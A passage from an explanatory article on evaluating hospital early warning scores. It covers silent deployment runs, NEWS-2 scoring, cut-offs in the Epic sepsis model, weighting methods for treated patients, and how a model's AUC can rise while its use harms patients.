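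Muting alerts can change accuracy as well as workload. When the Tufts researchers muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after an alert, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis muted alerts that would have been timely. Those early alarms would count as successes in the first-alert count.

### Running the score silently

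Past records usually hold the final version of each value, but live software can use only the data that has arrived. A blood result may reach the system hours after a nurse drew the blood, and a doctor may write up the morning's findings in the evening. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, warn that an evaluator who uses final values in place of the earlier ones gives the model information it wouldn't have had. Silent running removes this problem because the software receives only the data available at the time.

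*STEP* (2026), which describes software for testing AI that reads pathology slides, defines a silent trial as running a frozen model on live data where the hospital means to use it, without showing clinicians its predictions. It cites a review that counted 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Silent trials have no standard procedure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. Some researchers gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

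The first purpose of a silent run is to find faults in the data. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an early warning score for medical inpatients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. During its silent run, the hospital switched to a new test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the team had to rescale the values. Database connections were unreliable, so the team also dropped medications and nurses' notes from the inputs, and the model performed no worse without them. Because repairs like these mean that the model isn't strictly frozen, a silent run works best in two stages, first repairs and then measurement, which should include only scores computed after the last change.

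The length of the second stage should depend more on the number of deteriorations than on the number of months. Sepsis Watch at Duke University had a silent period of three months, and CHARTwatch's team planned four months and added six when the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the ward. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran a deterioration score silently for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit with about 100 beds. The score detected 73% of the 99 events recorded (95% confidence interval 64% to 81%). Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points requires about 250 events. If 5% of patients deteriorate, as on the example ward, that means about 5,000 patients, or 15 months on a ward with 4,000 admissions a year, roughly the size of the CHARTwatch ward. Few hospitals will wait that long, and if the alerts work, patients go without the benefit in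 the meantime. Accepting a wider interval or running the score silently on several wards at once may be more practical.

### Setting the threshold and the workload

A hospital can choose a provisional threshold from past records and use the silent run to check it. For the children's score, *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* plotted the share of events with an alert in the preceding 24 hours against the number of alerts per patient-day. It did this for scores computed every 1, 2 or 12 hours, with and without a muting period after each alert. Tweedy and colleagues then fixed the threshold at the value that had detected 80% of events in the past records, with 12 hours of muting. In the silent run, it detected 73% of events and produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, compared with 0.20 in the past records. With 99 events, the drop in sensitivity could be due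 to chance.

At that rate, a unit with 96 children would get roughly 20 alerts a day. Only 4% of alerts, or about 1 in 25, came 1–24 hours before an event. Tweedy and colleagues accept that this may be too many false alarms for a message that interrupts people. They suggest sending alerts only for the highest risks, and showing moderate risks on a display or raising them at team meetings.

Other teams started with how many alerts, or false alerts, staff could handle. Clinicians at St. Michael's recommended two false alerts for each true one, and Pou-Prom and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a positive predictive value of 40% in past records. In the silent data it was 31%, or 2.3 false alerts per true one. This was still close to the clinicians' ratio because the team had aimed for a higher value than the ratio required. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning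 Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the team at Duke settled on up to four high-risk alerts an hour as the right load for the one nurse who would handle them.

To check the threshold, the Duke team also had clinical leaders review 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. Most urgent decisions had been made by then, so the review was unlikely to change care. But the leaders could see the model's output, and they had instructions to contact the ward if a patient needed immediate help. Any other instruction would be hard to defend. After such a call, though, the test is no longer silent for that patient, so the hospital should log the call to let the evaluator account for it.

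### Comparing the score with what staff already knew

An alert adds little if staff are already attending to the patient. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested an earlier version of the sepsis model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers also left out scores from after staff had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had taken one of these steps before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from data that reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

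The updated model's AUC per stay fell much less. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, it went from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when they moved the cut-off to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Alerts were live in both studies and could have prompted some of the orders that signalled this suspicion, a problem that a silent run avoids.

Yang and colleagues advise choosing in advance which sign of clinician recognition to use, such as a note of concern, a test order or the start of treatment, and then repeating the analysis with other signs. Each sign gives a different time, and a nurse may have been worried well before any of them. Yang and colleagues also point out that a cut-off changes which patients and hours remain in the analysis, so the fall in AUC doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians.

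A more direct comparison is with the warnings staff already have. In the children's unit, clinical teams met every 12 hours to identify patients at high risk. They had identified the child in advance in 23% of events, the unit's existing automated tool had flagged 39%, and the silent score detected 73%. The silent score generated more alerts than the automated tool, but it still detected 61% of events when its threshold was set to match the tool's workload.

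These differences probably make the silent score look better than it is because, as in the NEWS-2 comparison at Nottingham, staff could act on the teams' warnings but not on the score's. The teams' list also served a different purpose from the score, since it could include children at risk for other reasons, such as a difficult removal of a breathing tube. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the score identified some at-risk children whom the teams had missed. A sounder test would take the children whom neither the team nor the existing tool had flagged, and count how many of those flagged by the silent score went on to deteriorate.

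### What a silent run leaves open

A silent run records outcomes that existing care has already changed. In the second section's example, a silent score that flagged all 100 patients would have a positive predictive value of 30%, because 30 of them would deteriorate under usual care. Without treatment, 50 would have deteriorated. The 30% is the right figure for deciding whether to send alerts, but it understates how well the score recognises illness.

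The same thing happens outside hospitals. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. The researchers ran it for a year alongside the existing system for giving rental assistance. During the year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, but 12 received rental assistance through the existing system. If the assistance didn't cause anyone to use the services, between 22 and 34 of the 100 would have used them without it.

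Results from a silent run also go out of date when usual care changes. CHARTwatch's silent test data came from January to May 2020, when the hospital was moving patients between units and creating new teams for Covid-19. Some hospitals can't run a full silent comparison. Wong and colleagues wanted to run the old and new sepsis models silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so only the old model ran silently, after the new one had replaced it.

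A silent run of any length cannot show how staff would respond to alerts or whether their response would work. It gives the number of true positives in Schuler and colleagues' formula, but not ρ. To estimate ρ, an evaluator needs to compare patients whose staff see the alerts with similar patients whose staff do not. A randomised trial can do this by keeping the software silent for one group, as can a controlled rollout like the one Kaiser Permanente later used for the Advance Alert Monitor.

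## Judging the accuracy of an early warning score already in use

Silent running works only for a score that staff have never seen. Hospital staff have long been using the most common scores, so an evaluator has to work with records from wards where staff were already responding to them. The aim is still to find the usual-care figures, which for the strong score on the example ward were a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 40%.

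### How NEWS turns vital signs into responses

The Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and revised it in 2017 as NEWS-2, the version in the Nottingham study. At each round of observations, a nurse takes six readings, notes whether the patient is breathing air or extra oxygen, and looks up the points:

| Reading | 3 points | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 points |
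|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 8 or fewer | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 91 or less | 92–93 | 94–95 | 96 or more | | | |
| Breathing | | extra oxygen | | air | | | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 90 or less | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | 220 or more |
| Pulse | 40 or less | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | 131 or more |
| Consciousness | | | | alert | | | confused or hard to rouse |
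| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or less | | 35.1–36.0 | 36.1–38.0 | 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | |

NEWS-2 adds a second oxygen scale for patients whose lung condition calls for a lower saturation target. The total runs from 0 to 20. An alert patient breathing air scores 2 for 22 breaths a minute, 1 for 95% saturation, 1 for a systolic blood pressure of 108, 2 for a pulse of 112 and 1 for a temperature of 38.4 °C, which gives a total of 7.

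The total score determines how staff respond. At 0, nurses repeat the readings at least every 12 hours, and at 1–4 every four to six hours. At 5 or 6, they repeat them every hour and call for an urgent review by a clinician trained in acute illness. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A score of 3 on any single reading also requires hourly checks and an urgent review.

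Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* that experts set the NEWS points by consensus instead of fitting them to data, and that a total has no fixed probability. A patient with 7 points is in more danger than one with 3, but the chart gives no percentage for either. An evaluator can measure how well NEWS ranks patients and how many deteriorations a threshold catches, but cannot measure its calibration, because there are no forecast probabilities to compare with the outcomes.

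In 2007 Britain's health guidance body, NICE, recommended early warning systems for all adults in acute hospitals, and Gerry and colleagues estimated that such scores are used hundreds of millions of times a year. Records from British wards since then usually describe patients whose high scores, on NEWS or an older system, brought someone to the bedside. Those visits prevent some of the outcomes that an evaluator would count. High scores also lead to more frequent readings. A patient who scores 0 may add two sets of readings a day, while one who scores 5 adds 24. If the evaluator counts each set as a separate case, a patient who stays at 5 for a day and recovers under treatment adds 24 false alarms.

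### How researchers have tested these scores

Gerry and colleagues found 95 studies, published between 2001 and 2019, that developed or tested an early warning score for adult inpatients. Of the 84 that tested a score on new patients, 40 tested NEWS. Death was an outcome in 66 of the 84, and unplanned admission to intensive care in 22. Gonem and colleagues object that testing scores on such outcomes assumes, without proof, that the body changes in the same way before a death or a transfer as before a treatable infection or breathing failure.

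Gerry and colleagues recommend choosing an outcome that appropriate treatment can prevent. That is sound advice for developing a score, since there is little point in predicting what nobody can change. It causes a problem for a score already in use, because staff have already prevented some of these outcomes, which therefore don't appear in the records.

The time windows also varied. The two most common were the rest of the hospital stay, used in 58 of the 84 studies, and the next 24 hours, used in 56. Some studies used both. Gerry and colleagues argue that a score tested over a whole stay or 30 days identifies people who are generally unwell, and that signs of a coming deterioration probably appear a few days ahead at most. A long window also gives staff more time to change the outcome after the reading.

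Most studies used one set of readings per patient, usually the first after admission, although nurses use these scores throughout a stay. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020) reviewed 48 studies in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* and sorted them by what counted as a case. In 34 studies a case was a patient's whole stay, in 12 it was a single set of readings, and two tried both. Where researchers combined several scores from one stay, they usually took the highest, which they could identify only once the patient had gone home or died.

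Published figures are hard to compare because studies differ in how often they score each patient. Fang and colleagues cite a Google model that predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.93–0.94, and a test of NEWS with an AUC of 0.89–0.90. Google's researchers scored each patient once, at the start of the stay, while the NEWS researchers scored every set of readings. The difference of about 0.04 could come from the models or from how often patients were scored.

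Gerry and colleagues also assessed each study with PROBAST, a checklist of 23 questions about how researchers chose patients, predictors, outcomes and statistical methods. All 95 studies had a high risk of bias, mostly because of common methodological problems. Guidance recommends including at least 100 patients with the outcome, but a quarter of the validation studies had fewer than 35. Of the 63 validation studies that mentioned missing readings, 36 dropped the incomplete records, which can bias the results because nurses tend to take more complete readings from sicker patients.

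Neither review solves the problem that treatment can prevent the outcomes a score predicts. Fang and colleagues excluded prospective studies in which the score was already guiding care, because the results would partly reflect staff compliance and the availability of rapid response teams. But retrospective studies can use records from wards where staff were also acting on the score, so their results can depend on the same factors. Using records from before the score was introduced helps to some extent. Two British studies in Gerry and colleagues' list tested NEWS on patients from 2006–08, before it existed, so staff could not have been acting on it. They may still have been following another score based on the same readings.

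### Unplanned transfers at a Norwegian hospital

*Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) covers a 200-bed hospital that follows the college's response rules. The researchers read the notes of every adult moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive or intermediate care in 2019. In 264 transfers, the patient had at least one complete NEWS in the preceding 24 hours. The score had reached 5 in 164 of these transfers (62%) and 7 in 121 (46%).

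How often NEWS missed a transfer depended on the illness. The score reached 5 before 64 of the 75 transfers for breathing failure and 34 of the 41 for sepsis, but before only 2 of the 15 for suspected heart attack. Internal bleeding, irregular heartbeats and kidney trouble were also more common among the patients it missed. Half of the 164 transfers it flagged involved patients who had already scored 5 or more during the two days before, so the warning added little to what staff knew. Torvik and colleagues conclude that NEWS was likely to have given staff new information in at most 31% of transfers.

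False alarms looked just as bad. In a later year of records from the same hospital, 18% of adult ward admissions reached a NEWS of 5 at some point, and nurses recorded more than 12,000 sets of readings at that level. Torvik and colleagues compared those readings with the fewer than 200 transfers to intensive care that such scores would catch. Some of the patients who were not transferred were probably never in danger, and some may have stayed out of intensive care because a doctor came when their score reached 5. Staff also decide whom to transfer, so the score may have prompted some of the transfers it appears to predict.

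The measured sensitivity of 62% could be lower than it would have been under usual care, because responses to NEWS may have prevented some flagged patients from needing a transfer. If they prevented a fifth of those transfers, 205 flagged patients would have been transferred under usual care, along with the same 100 unflagged ones, and sensitivity would have been 205 out of 305, or 67%. For sensitivity to have been 80%, staff would have had to prevent 236 of 400 transfers among flagged patients, or nearly 60%.

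An effect that large is hard to believe. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores*, a systematic review, pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of death were about a fifth lower with NEWS. It rated this evidence as low-certainty, and eight of the studies only compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced the score. The prevention paradox therefore probably explains only a few points of the shortfall in sensitivity. It could explain far more of the false alarms, since the calculation leaves out patients whom staff treated on the ward and who would never have needed a transfer.

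### The Epic sepsis model and the choice of cut-off

Gerry and colleagues wrote about scores that nurses add up from a chart. The timing of the forecast matters even more with software that reads the whole record, because the record accumulates signs of what clinicians already suspect. In the Michigan study described in the previous section, Kamran and colleagues tested the sepsis model that the US company Epic builds into its hospital records software. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an external validation of the same model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, also on Michigan patients.

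A study of Epic's sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63 when calculated only from scores recorded before sepsis began, well below the 0.76–0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). It flagged only 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in most of those 843 cases. In the other 183, an alert might have drawn attention to sepsis they had missed.

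The AUC rose to 0.80 when the team included scores from the first three hours after sepsis began. Put beside Kamran and colleagues' figures, the pattern is plain:

| Scores counted | AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | Kamran and colleagues |
| Up to 3 hours after sepsis began | 0.80 | Wong, Singh and colleagues |
| Before sepsis began | 0.63 | Wong, Singh and colleagues |
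| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | Kamran and colleagues |
| Before staff first ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | Kamran and colleagues |

Two studies at the same hospital found almost the same AUC when they stopped counting at the onset of sepsis, which suggests that the low figure is not peculiar to one analysis. The last row comes closest to showing whether the model identifies patients before the staff do, which is what a hospital buying alerts wants to know. Lauritsen (2021), working with Danish sepsis data, likewise concluded that clinicians need to consider how developers frame a prediction task.

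A cut-off can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a score is pure noise, and the evaluator compares each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis have 5 scores before the cut-off, and the others, who have no cut-off, have 50. When a patient with sepsis is compared with one without, the highest of their 55 scores is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the patient with sepsis only one time in 11. The AUC is therefore 0.09 instead of the 0.5 expected from chance. An evaluator who finds an AUC below 0.5 should first check whether the patients without the outcome had a comparable cut-off.

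Another alert already in use can also distort the figures, as at Nottingham. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) retrospectively applied the Epic model to 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals that were considering adopting it. Staff there were already getting alerts from an older rule based on signs such as temperature, pulse and breathing rate, so some of the Epic model's apparent false alarms may have been for patients whom the older alerts helped.

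### Ignoring, dropping or censoring the treated patients

Moving the cut-off deals with forecasts that arrive too late, but not with outcomes that staff prevented. To account for those, the evaluator has to decide how to handle the treated patients.

The strong score flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Under usual care, 40 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900 deteriorate. Alerts are now live, and a response halves a patient's risk, but staff are busy and respond to only 80 alerts. The other 20 flagged patients get usual care. Suppose for now that chance alone decides which 20. Of the 80 patients who get a response, 32 would have deteriorated without one and 16 still do. Of the 20 who don't get a response, 8 deteriorate.

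| Method | Flagged cases counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care (the target) | 40 of 100 | 80% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Ignore treatment | 24 of 100 | 71% | 24% | 0.81 |
| Drop treated patients | 8 of 20 | 44% | 40% | 0.72 |
| Weight untreated patients by 5 | 40 of 100 | 80% | 40% | 0.87 |

Ignoring treatment lowers every figure, as in the first section. Dropping the treated patients corrects the positive predictive value, because the 20 flagged patients who remain are a fair sample of the original 100. But it lowers sensitivity to 44%, which is worse than ignoring treatment, because it removes four fifths of the flagged patients and none of the unflagged ones.

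In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), Romin Pajouheshnia and colleagues used simulated data to compare ways of handling treated patients. Excluding them gave correct results only when treatment was random. On a ward with alerts, treatment is never random across all patients, even if staff choose at random among flagged patients, because alerts lead staff to treat patients with high scores.

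A third method is to *censor* patients when their treatment starts. In survival studies, statisticians censor people they lose track of, for example because they move away. They count each person up to that moment and assume that the people still under observation can show what would have happened next.

Censoring treated patients has an advantage over dropping them when treatment takes time to arrive. Suppose 10 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate within six hours, before anyone responds, and staff then treat 60 of the other 90, chosen at random. Under usual care, 30 of those 90 would have deteriorated later, so the true risk is 40%, and 10 of the 30 untreated patients do deteriorate. Dropping the 60 treated patients leaves 20 deteriorations among 40 patients, or 50%. This is too high because patients had to stay well for six hours to be treated, so dropping them removes only people who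 had got through that period. Censoring keeps their first six hours in the calculation. The chance of staying well is then 90/100 for the first period and 20/30 for the second, which multiply to 60%, giving the correct risk of 40%.

This works only if the patients staff treated were no sicker than those they left untreated. If staff treated the 60 who looked worst, and only 3 of the remaining 30 deteriorate, the same calculation gives a risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Clinicians treat people because they look ill, so plain censoring will usually understate the risk.

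### Weighting the patients whom staff left untreated

Inverse probability weighting tries to correct for the way staff chose. Write A = 0 if staff did not respond to a patient's alert, L for everything in the records that influenced their choice, and e(L) = P(A = 0 | L) for the probability that staff would leave a patient like this one. Each untreated patient then counts 1/e(L) times, and the estimated number of deteriorations under usual care is

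the sum of Y / e(L) over the patients with A = 0.

On the example ward, staff left one in five flagged patients untreated, so e is 0.2 and each of the 20 untreated patients represents five flagged patients. Eight of the 20 deteriorated, and 8 × 5 gives the true figure of 40.

Now suppose that staff didn't choose at random which patients to leave. Of the 100 flagged patients, 60 look ill, and 36 of them would deteriorate under usual care. The other 40 look well, and 4 of them would deteriorate. If staff leave only 20 patients who look well, 2 deteriorate. An evaluator who knows only that staff left one in five multiplies by five again and gets 10. That is a quarter of the true number, 40, and the evaluator can't detect the error from the calculation alone.

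The records can correct the estimate if nurses noted who looked ill and staff left at least some of those patients without a response. Suppose staff respond to 55 of the 60 patients who look ill and 20 of the 40 who look well. Of the 5 ill-looking patients without a response, 3 deteriorate, and of the 20 well-looking ones, 2 do. Staff do not respond to a quarter of the 100 patients, so multiplying all 5 deteriorations by four gives an estimate of 20. With separate weights, each ill-looking patient counts 60/5 = 12 times and each well-looking one 40/20 = 2 times, so the estimate is 36 + 4 = 40.

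Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Most of that estimate comes from five people, and it would have been 28 if one fewer of them had deteriorated. Evaluators should report how many untreated patients the estimate depends on and how large the largest weights are. A ward with thousands of alerts may have only a few dozen patients who looked very ill and got no response, and evaluators should read their records closely. Some may have been dying patients who had agreed to no further treatment, in which case they don't represent the other patients well.

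Weighting depends on three conditions. The first is that the records contain every reason that affected both the staff's choice and the patient's outcome. A doctor may treat a patient who looks unwell, for example, and that reason is rarely recorded. The second is positivity, meaning that staff left some patients of every kind untreated. The third is that the untreated patients got usual care, since those are the outcomes the evaluator wants to measure. In simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, weighting and then dropping the treated patients gave correct results when the method's assumptions held, and wrong ones when a reason for treatment was missing from the data or when some kinds of patient always got treatment.

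Alerts make positivity especially hard to satisfy. If staff treat all 100 flagged patients, there are no untreated patients to weight, and so no estimate. The evaluator then has to take the effect of the response from another source. If a trial had shown that the response halves the risk, the evaluator could double the 20 observed cases to estimate that 40 would have occurred without it. The problem is harder to notice when staff respond to every patient with a NEWS of 7 or more and to some of those with 5 or 6. A statistical model of the staff's choices may still return an estimate for the whole group, but it does this by assuming that patients at 7 behave like patients at 6 with slightly more risk. Logged outages and muted alerts help because they provide data on untreated patients with high scores.

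The third condition depends on what counts as treatment. If the evaluator sets A = 1 for a response to the alert, weighting gives an estimate of usual-care risk. If A = 1 for anyone who got antibiotics or fluids, including patients whom nurses would have treated without the alert, it gives an estimate of the risk without treatment. In the second section's example, those risks were 30% and 50%. Hospital databases record which drugs patients got far more reliably than why they got them, so the risk without treatment is much easier to estimate, and a reader can easily mistake it for usual-care risk.

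Ward staff reconsider each patient's care at every round. Ruth Keogh and Nan van Geloven's 2024 paper, *Prediction under interventions*, sets out how to evaluate forecasts when decisions are repeated. They censor each patient when care departs from the course the forecast assumes, and weight those who remain by the inverse of their probability of having stayed on that course so far. They then use the weighted data to calculate calibration, the AUC and other measures as if every patient had followed that course.

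The weights can grow quickly. If staff leave a certain kind of patient untreated with probability 0.8 at each of six rounds in a day, the chance that such a patient is still untreated at the end of the day is 0.8⁶, or 26%, and each one who is gets a weight of about 4. If the probability is 0.5, the weight is 64. Forecasts covering a few hours are therefore easier to evaluate this way than forecasts covering several days.

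### Two million Danish admissions

The preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* is the largest attempt so far to correct an early warning score's accuracy for the effects of treatment. It used data from 2018 to 2023 from 15 Danish hospitals where NEWS was already in clinical use. To predict death within 24 hours, it compared NEWS with a machine-learning score that also used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history, and with NEWS-Light, which leaves out blood pressure and temperature. The researchers weighted patients by their estimated probability of treatment. They followed a framework from van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues' dialysis paper, in which evaluators state how a forecast deals with treatments that start after it is made.

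In the preprint, the AUC was 0.932 for the machine-learning score, 0.902 for NEWS and 0.879 for NEWS-Light. The researchers gave more weight to *net benefit*, which Gerry and colleagues had also recommended and had not found in any of their 95 studies. It counts the patients correctly flagged and subtracts a charge for false alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and p is the risk at which staff think an alert becomes worthwhile. If p is 10%, nine false positives offset one true positive. The strong score on the example ward has 40 true and 60 false positives per 1,000 patients, so its net benefit at that threshold is 0.040 − 0.060/9, or 333 per 10,000 patients.

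The prevention paradox distorts net benefit as badly as any other measure. If alerts go live and staff prevent half of the 40 deteriorations, the records contain 20 true and 80 false positives, and the net benefit falls to 111 per 10,000. An evaluator of a score in use therefore has to apply the weights before calculating net benefit.

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main results of a study of 2,080,765 hospital encounters, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The machine-learning score correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0–4 and 78.1 among those with 7 or more. NEWS without blood pressure and temperature correctly identified 0.1 fewer deaths per 10,000 than full NEWS in the low-scoring group and 60.2 fewer in the high-scoring group.

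The overall result is fairly robust. Most ward patients are at very low risk, and a model that ranks them slightly better changes few decisions. Even large errors in the weights would be unlikely to raise 2 per 10,000 to a figure that would justify replacing NEWS everywhere.

The result for patients with high scores is more doubtful. These patients were grouped by their NEWS, so NEWS can do little more to tell them apart, while the machine-learning score can use laboratory results and medical history. That is a real advantage if staff need help choosing among patients who all score 7 or more. But the response rules require an emergency assessment for these patients, so few of them can have gone without treatment, and those few have the largest weights. The figure of 78.1 therefore depends on the weighting far more than the overall figure does. Yesil makes the related point that records can't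 fully account for undocumented bedside decisions.

According to the preprint, NEWS-Light would save an estimated three minutes or so per patient encounter and free the equivalent of about 98 full-time staff a year. Before adopting it, a hospital should consider that the fluids staff give for low blood pressure can make low blood pressure look less dangerous than it is, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia patients. The weights can remove this effect only as far as the records show who got fluids and why. The risk is small for patients who score 0–4, because their blood pressure is rarely far from normal. But a nurse who stops measuring it may still miss a reading that would have moved a patient into the next group.

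## Why accuracy after deployment does not show benefit or harm

Hospitals are often advised to keep checking a model's AUC after staff begin using it, but a steady or rising AUC does not show that the model is safe. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a 2023 preprint published in the journal *Patterns* in 2025, Wouter van Amsterdam and four colleagues prove that a model can keep or improve its AUC while its use makes patients worse off, and that its AUC can fall because it is helping them.

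### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Their example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use less of it, and the centre decides to keep it for the patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers fit a model to the centre's records that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, and the centre now treats only them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited and still treats those who don't.

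To see what happens to the AUC, suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the first group and does not change it in the second.

| | Everyone treated (before the model) | Only slow-growing treated (the model's policy) | Only fast-growing treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing (of 100) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
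| Alive at six months, fast-growing (of 100) | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Under the model's policy, 20 more people die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises because the model forecasts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse, and without radiotherapy they do worse still. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would spare 100 people the side effects without reducing survival, but the AUC would stay at 0.60. Choosing among these policies by AUC would therefore mean choosing the one with the most deaths.

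Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a deliberately simple setting in which each patient has one feature X with two possible values, such as fast or slow growth. A model f gives the probability of the outcome for each value of X, and staff treat a patient if f(X) is above a threshold λ. Before the model was deployed, staff treated either everyone or no one. They call a model and its threshold *self-fulfilling* if the AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and *harmful* if some group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one.

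A model that everyone ignores counts as "self-fulfilling" here because its AUC does not change, although the term usually describes a forecast that makes its predicted outcome more likely. "Harmful" covers only effects on the outcome that the model predicts, so it leaves out side effects.

### What a rise in AUC means

When a model sorts patients into two groups, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag). If the outcome becomes more common among flagged patients, they make up a larger share of the patients who have it and a smaller share of those who don't, so sensitivity and specificity both rise. If it becomes more common among unflagged patients, both fall.

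Because staff used to treat everyone alike and now treat only one group, care changes for exactly one group. A change in AUC therefore shows which way that group's outcomes moved. To judge whether the move was good, the evaluator also needs to know whether the outcome is desirable and whom staff treated before:

| Staff now treat | Staff used to treat | Whose care changed | A rise in AUC means | A fall means |
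|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | High-risk patients, who gained treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Low-risk patients, who lost it | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Patients with poor prospects, who lost it | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Patients with good prospects, who gained it | Benefit | Harm |

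A ward that switches on alerts belongs in the top row if "treatment" means the response to an alert, which nobody got before. In the 1,000-patient example, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.79 because the response halved deterioration among the flagged patients. Suppose the response had instead harmed patients, perhaps because staff gave fluids to those with failing hearts, and 50 flagged patients had deteriorated rather than the 40 who would have without it. The AUC would have risen to 0.89, and a statistical alarm for declining accuracy would not have gone off.

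An evaluator learns even less from the direction of the change if the treatment helps everybody to some degree. The AUC always falls when staff give such a treatment to the patients at highest risk of a bad outcome, and never falls when they give it to patients with good prospects. Both results hold whether the model led staff to add treatment for the group that gets it or to take it away from the rest. They also hold whatever the AUC was on the old records, so a good result in earlier validation studies is no protection.

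To test whether this kind of harm requires extreme conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes over a grid of treatment effects, with odds ratios from 0.4 to 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment was beneficial on average, as regulators usually require. They appeared without extreme effects or large differences in effect between the two groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that US and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring AI after approval is mostly about predictive performance, and that monitoring performance alone would miss such cases.

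### Calibration before and after

A treatment that changes a group's risk should make the old forecasts wrong, so good calibration after deployment is not a sign of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, then in each group either care did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome.

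The proof is short. Let μ₀(x) be the rate of the outcome in group x before deployment and μ₁(x) the rate afterwards. Calibration before deployment means f(x) = μ₀(x), and calibration afterwards means f(x) = μ₁(x), so the two rates are equal. Write π₀(x) and π₁(x) for the old and new policies, which are 1 if staff treat group x and 0 if they don't. Then

μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = (π₁(x) − π₀(x)) × (P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)).

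The left side is zero, so either the policy did not change or the treatment has no effect in that group. On the example ward, the 40% forecast for flagged patients stays accurate only if 40% of them still deteriorate once the alerts are on. The paper concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

A model that stays calibrated after deployment can still have helped patients, because ending a useless treatment can be a good decision. If the cancer centre had treated only the fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided pointless side effects. The centre wanted a model for this purpose.

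The proof also assumes that there are only two groups and that their forecasts differ. A real score uses many features, and patients with the same forecast can respond differently to treatment. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients have an infection and 50 have heart failure, and 20 in each group would deteriorate under usual care. The alerts prompt staff to give everyone fluids, which prevents 10 deteriorations among the infected patients and causes 10 among those with heart failure. Forty patients still deteriorate, so the 40% forecast is still calibrated, even though the alerts changed the outcomes of 20 patients.

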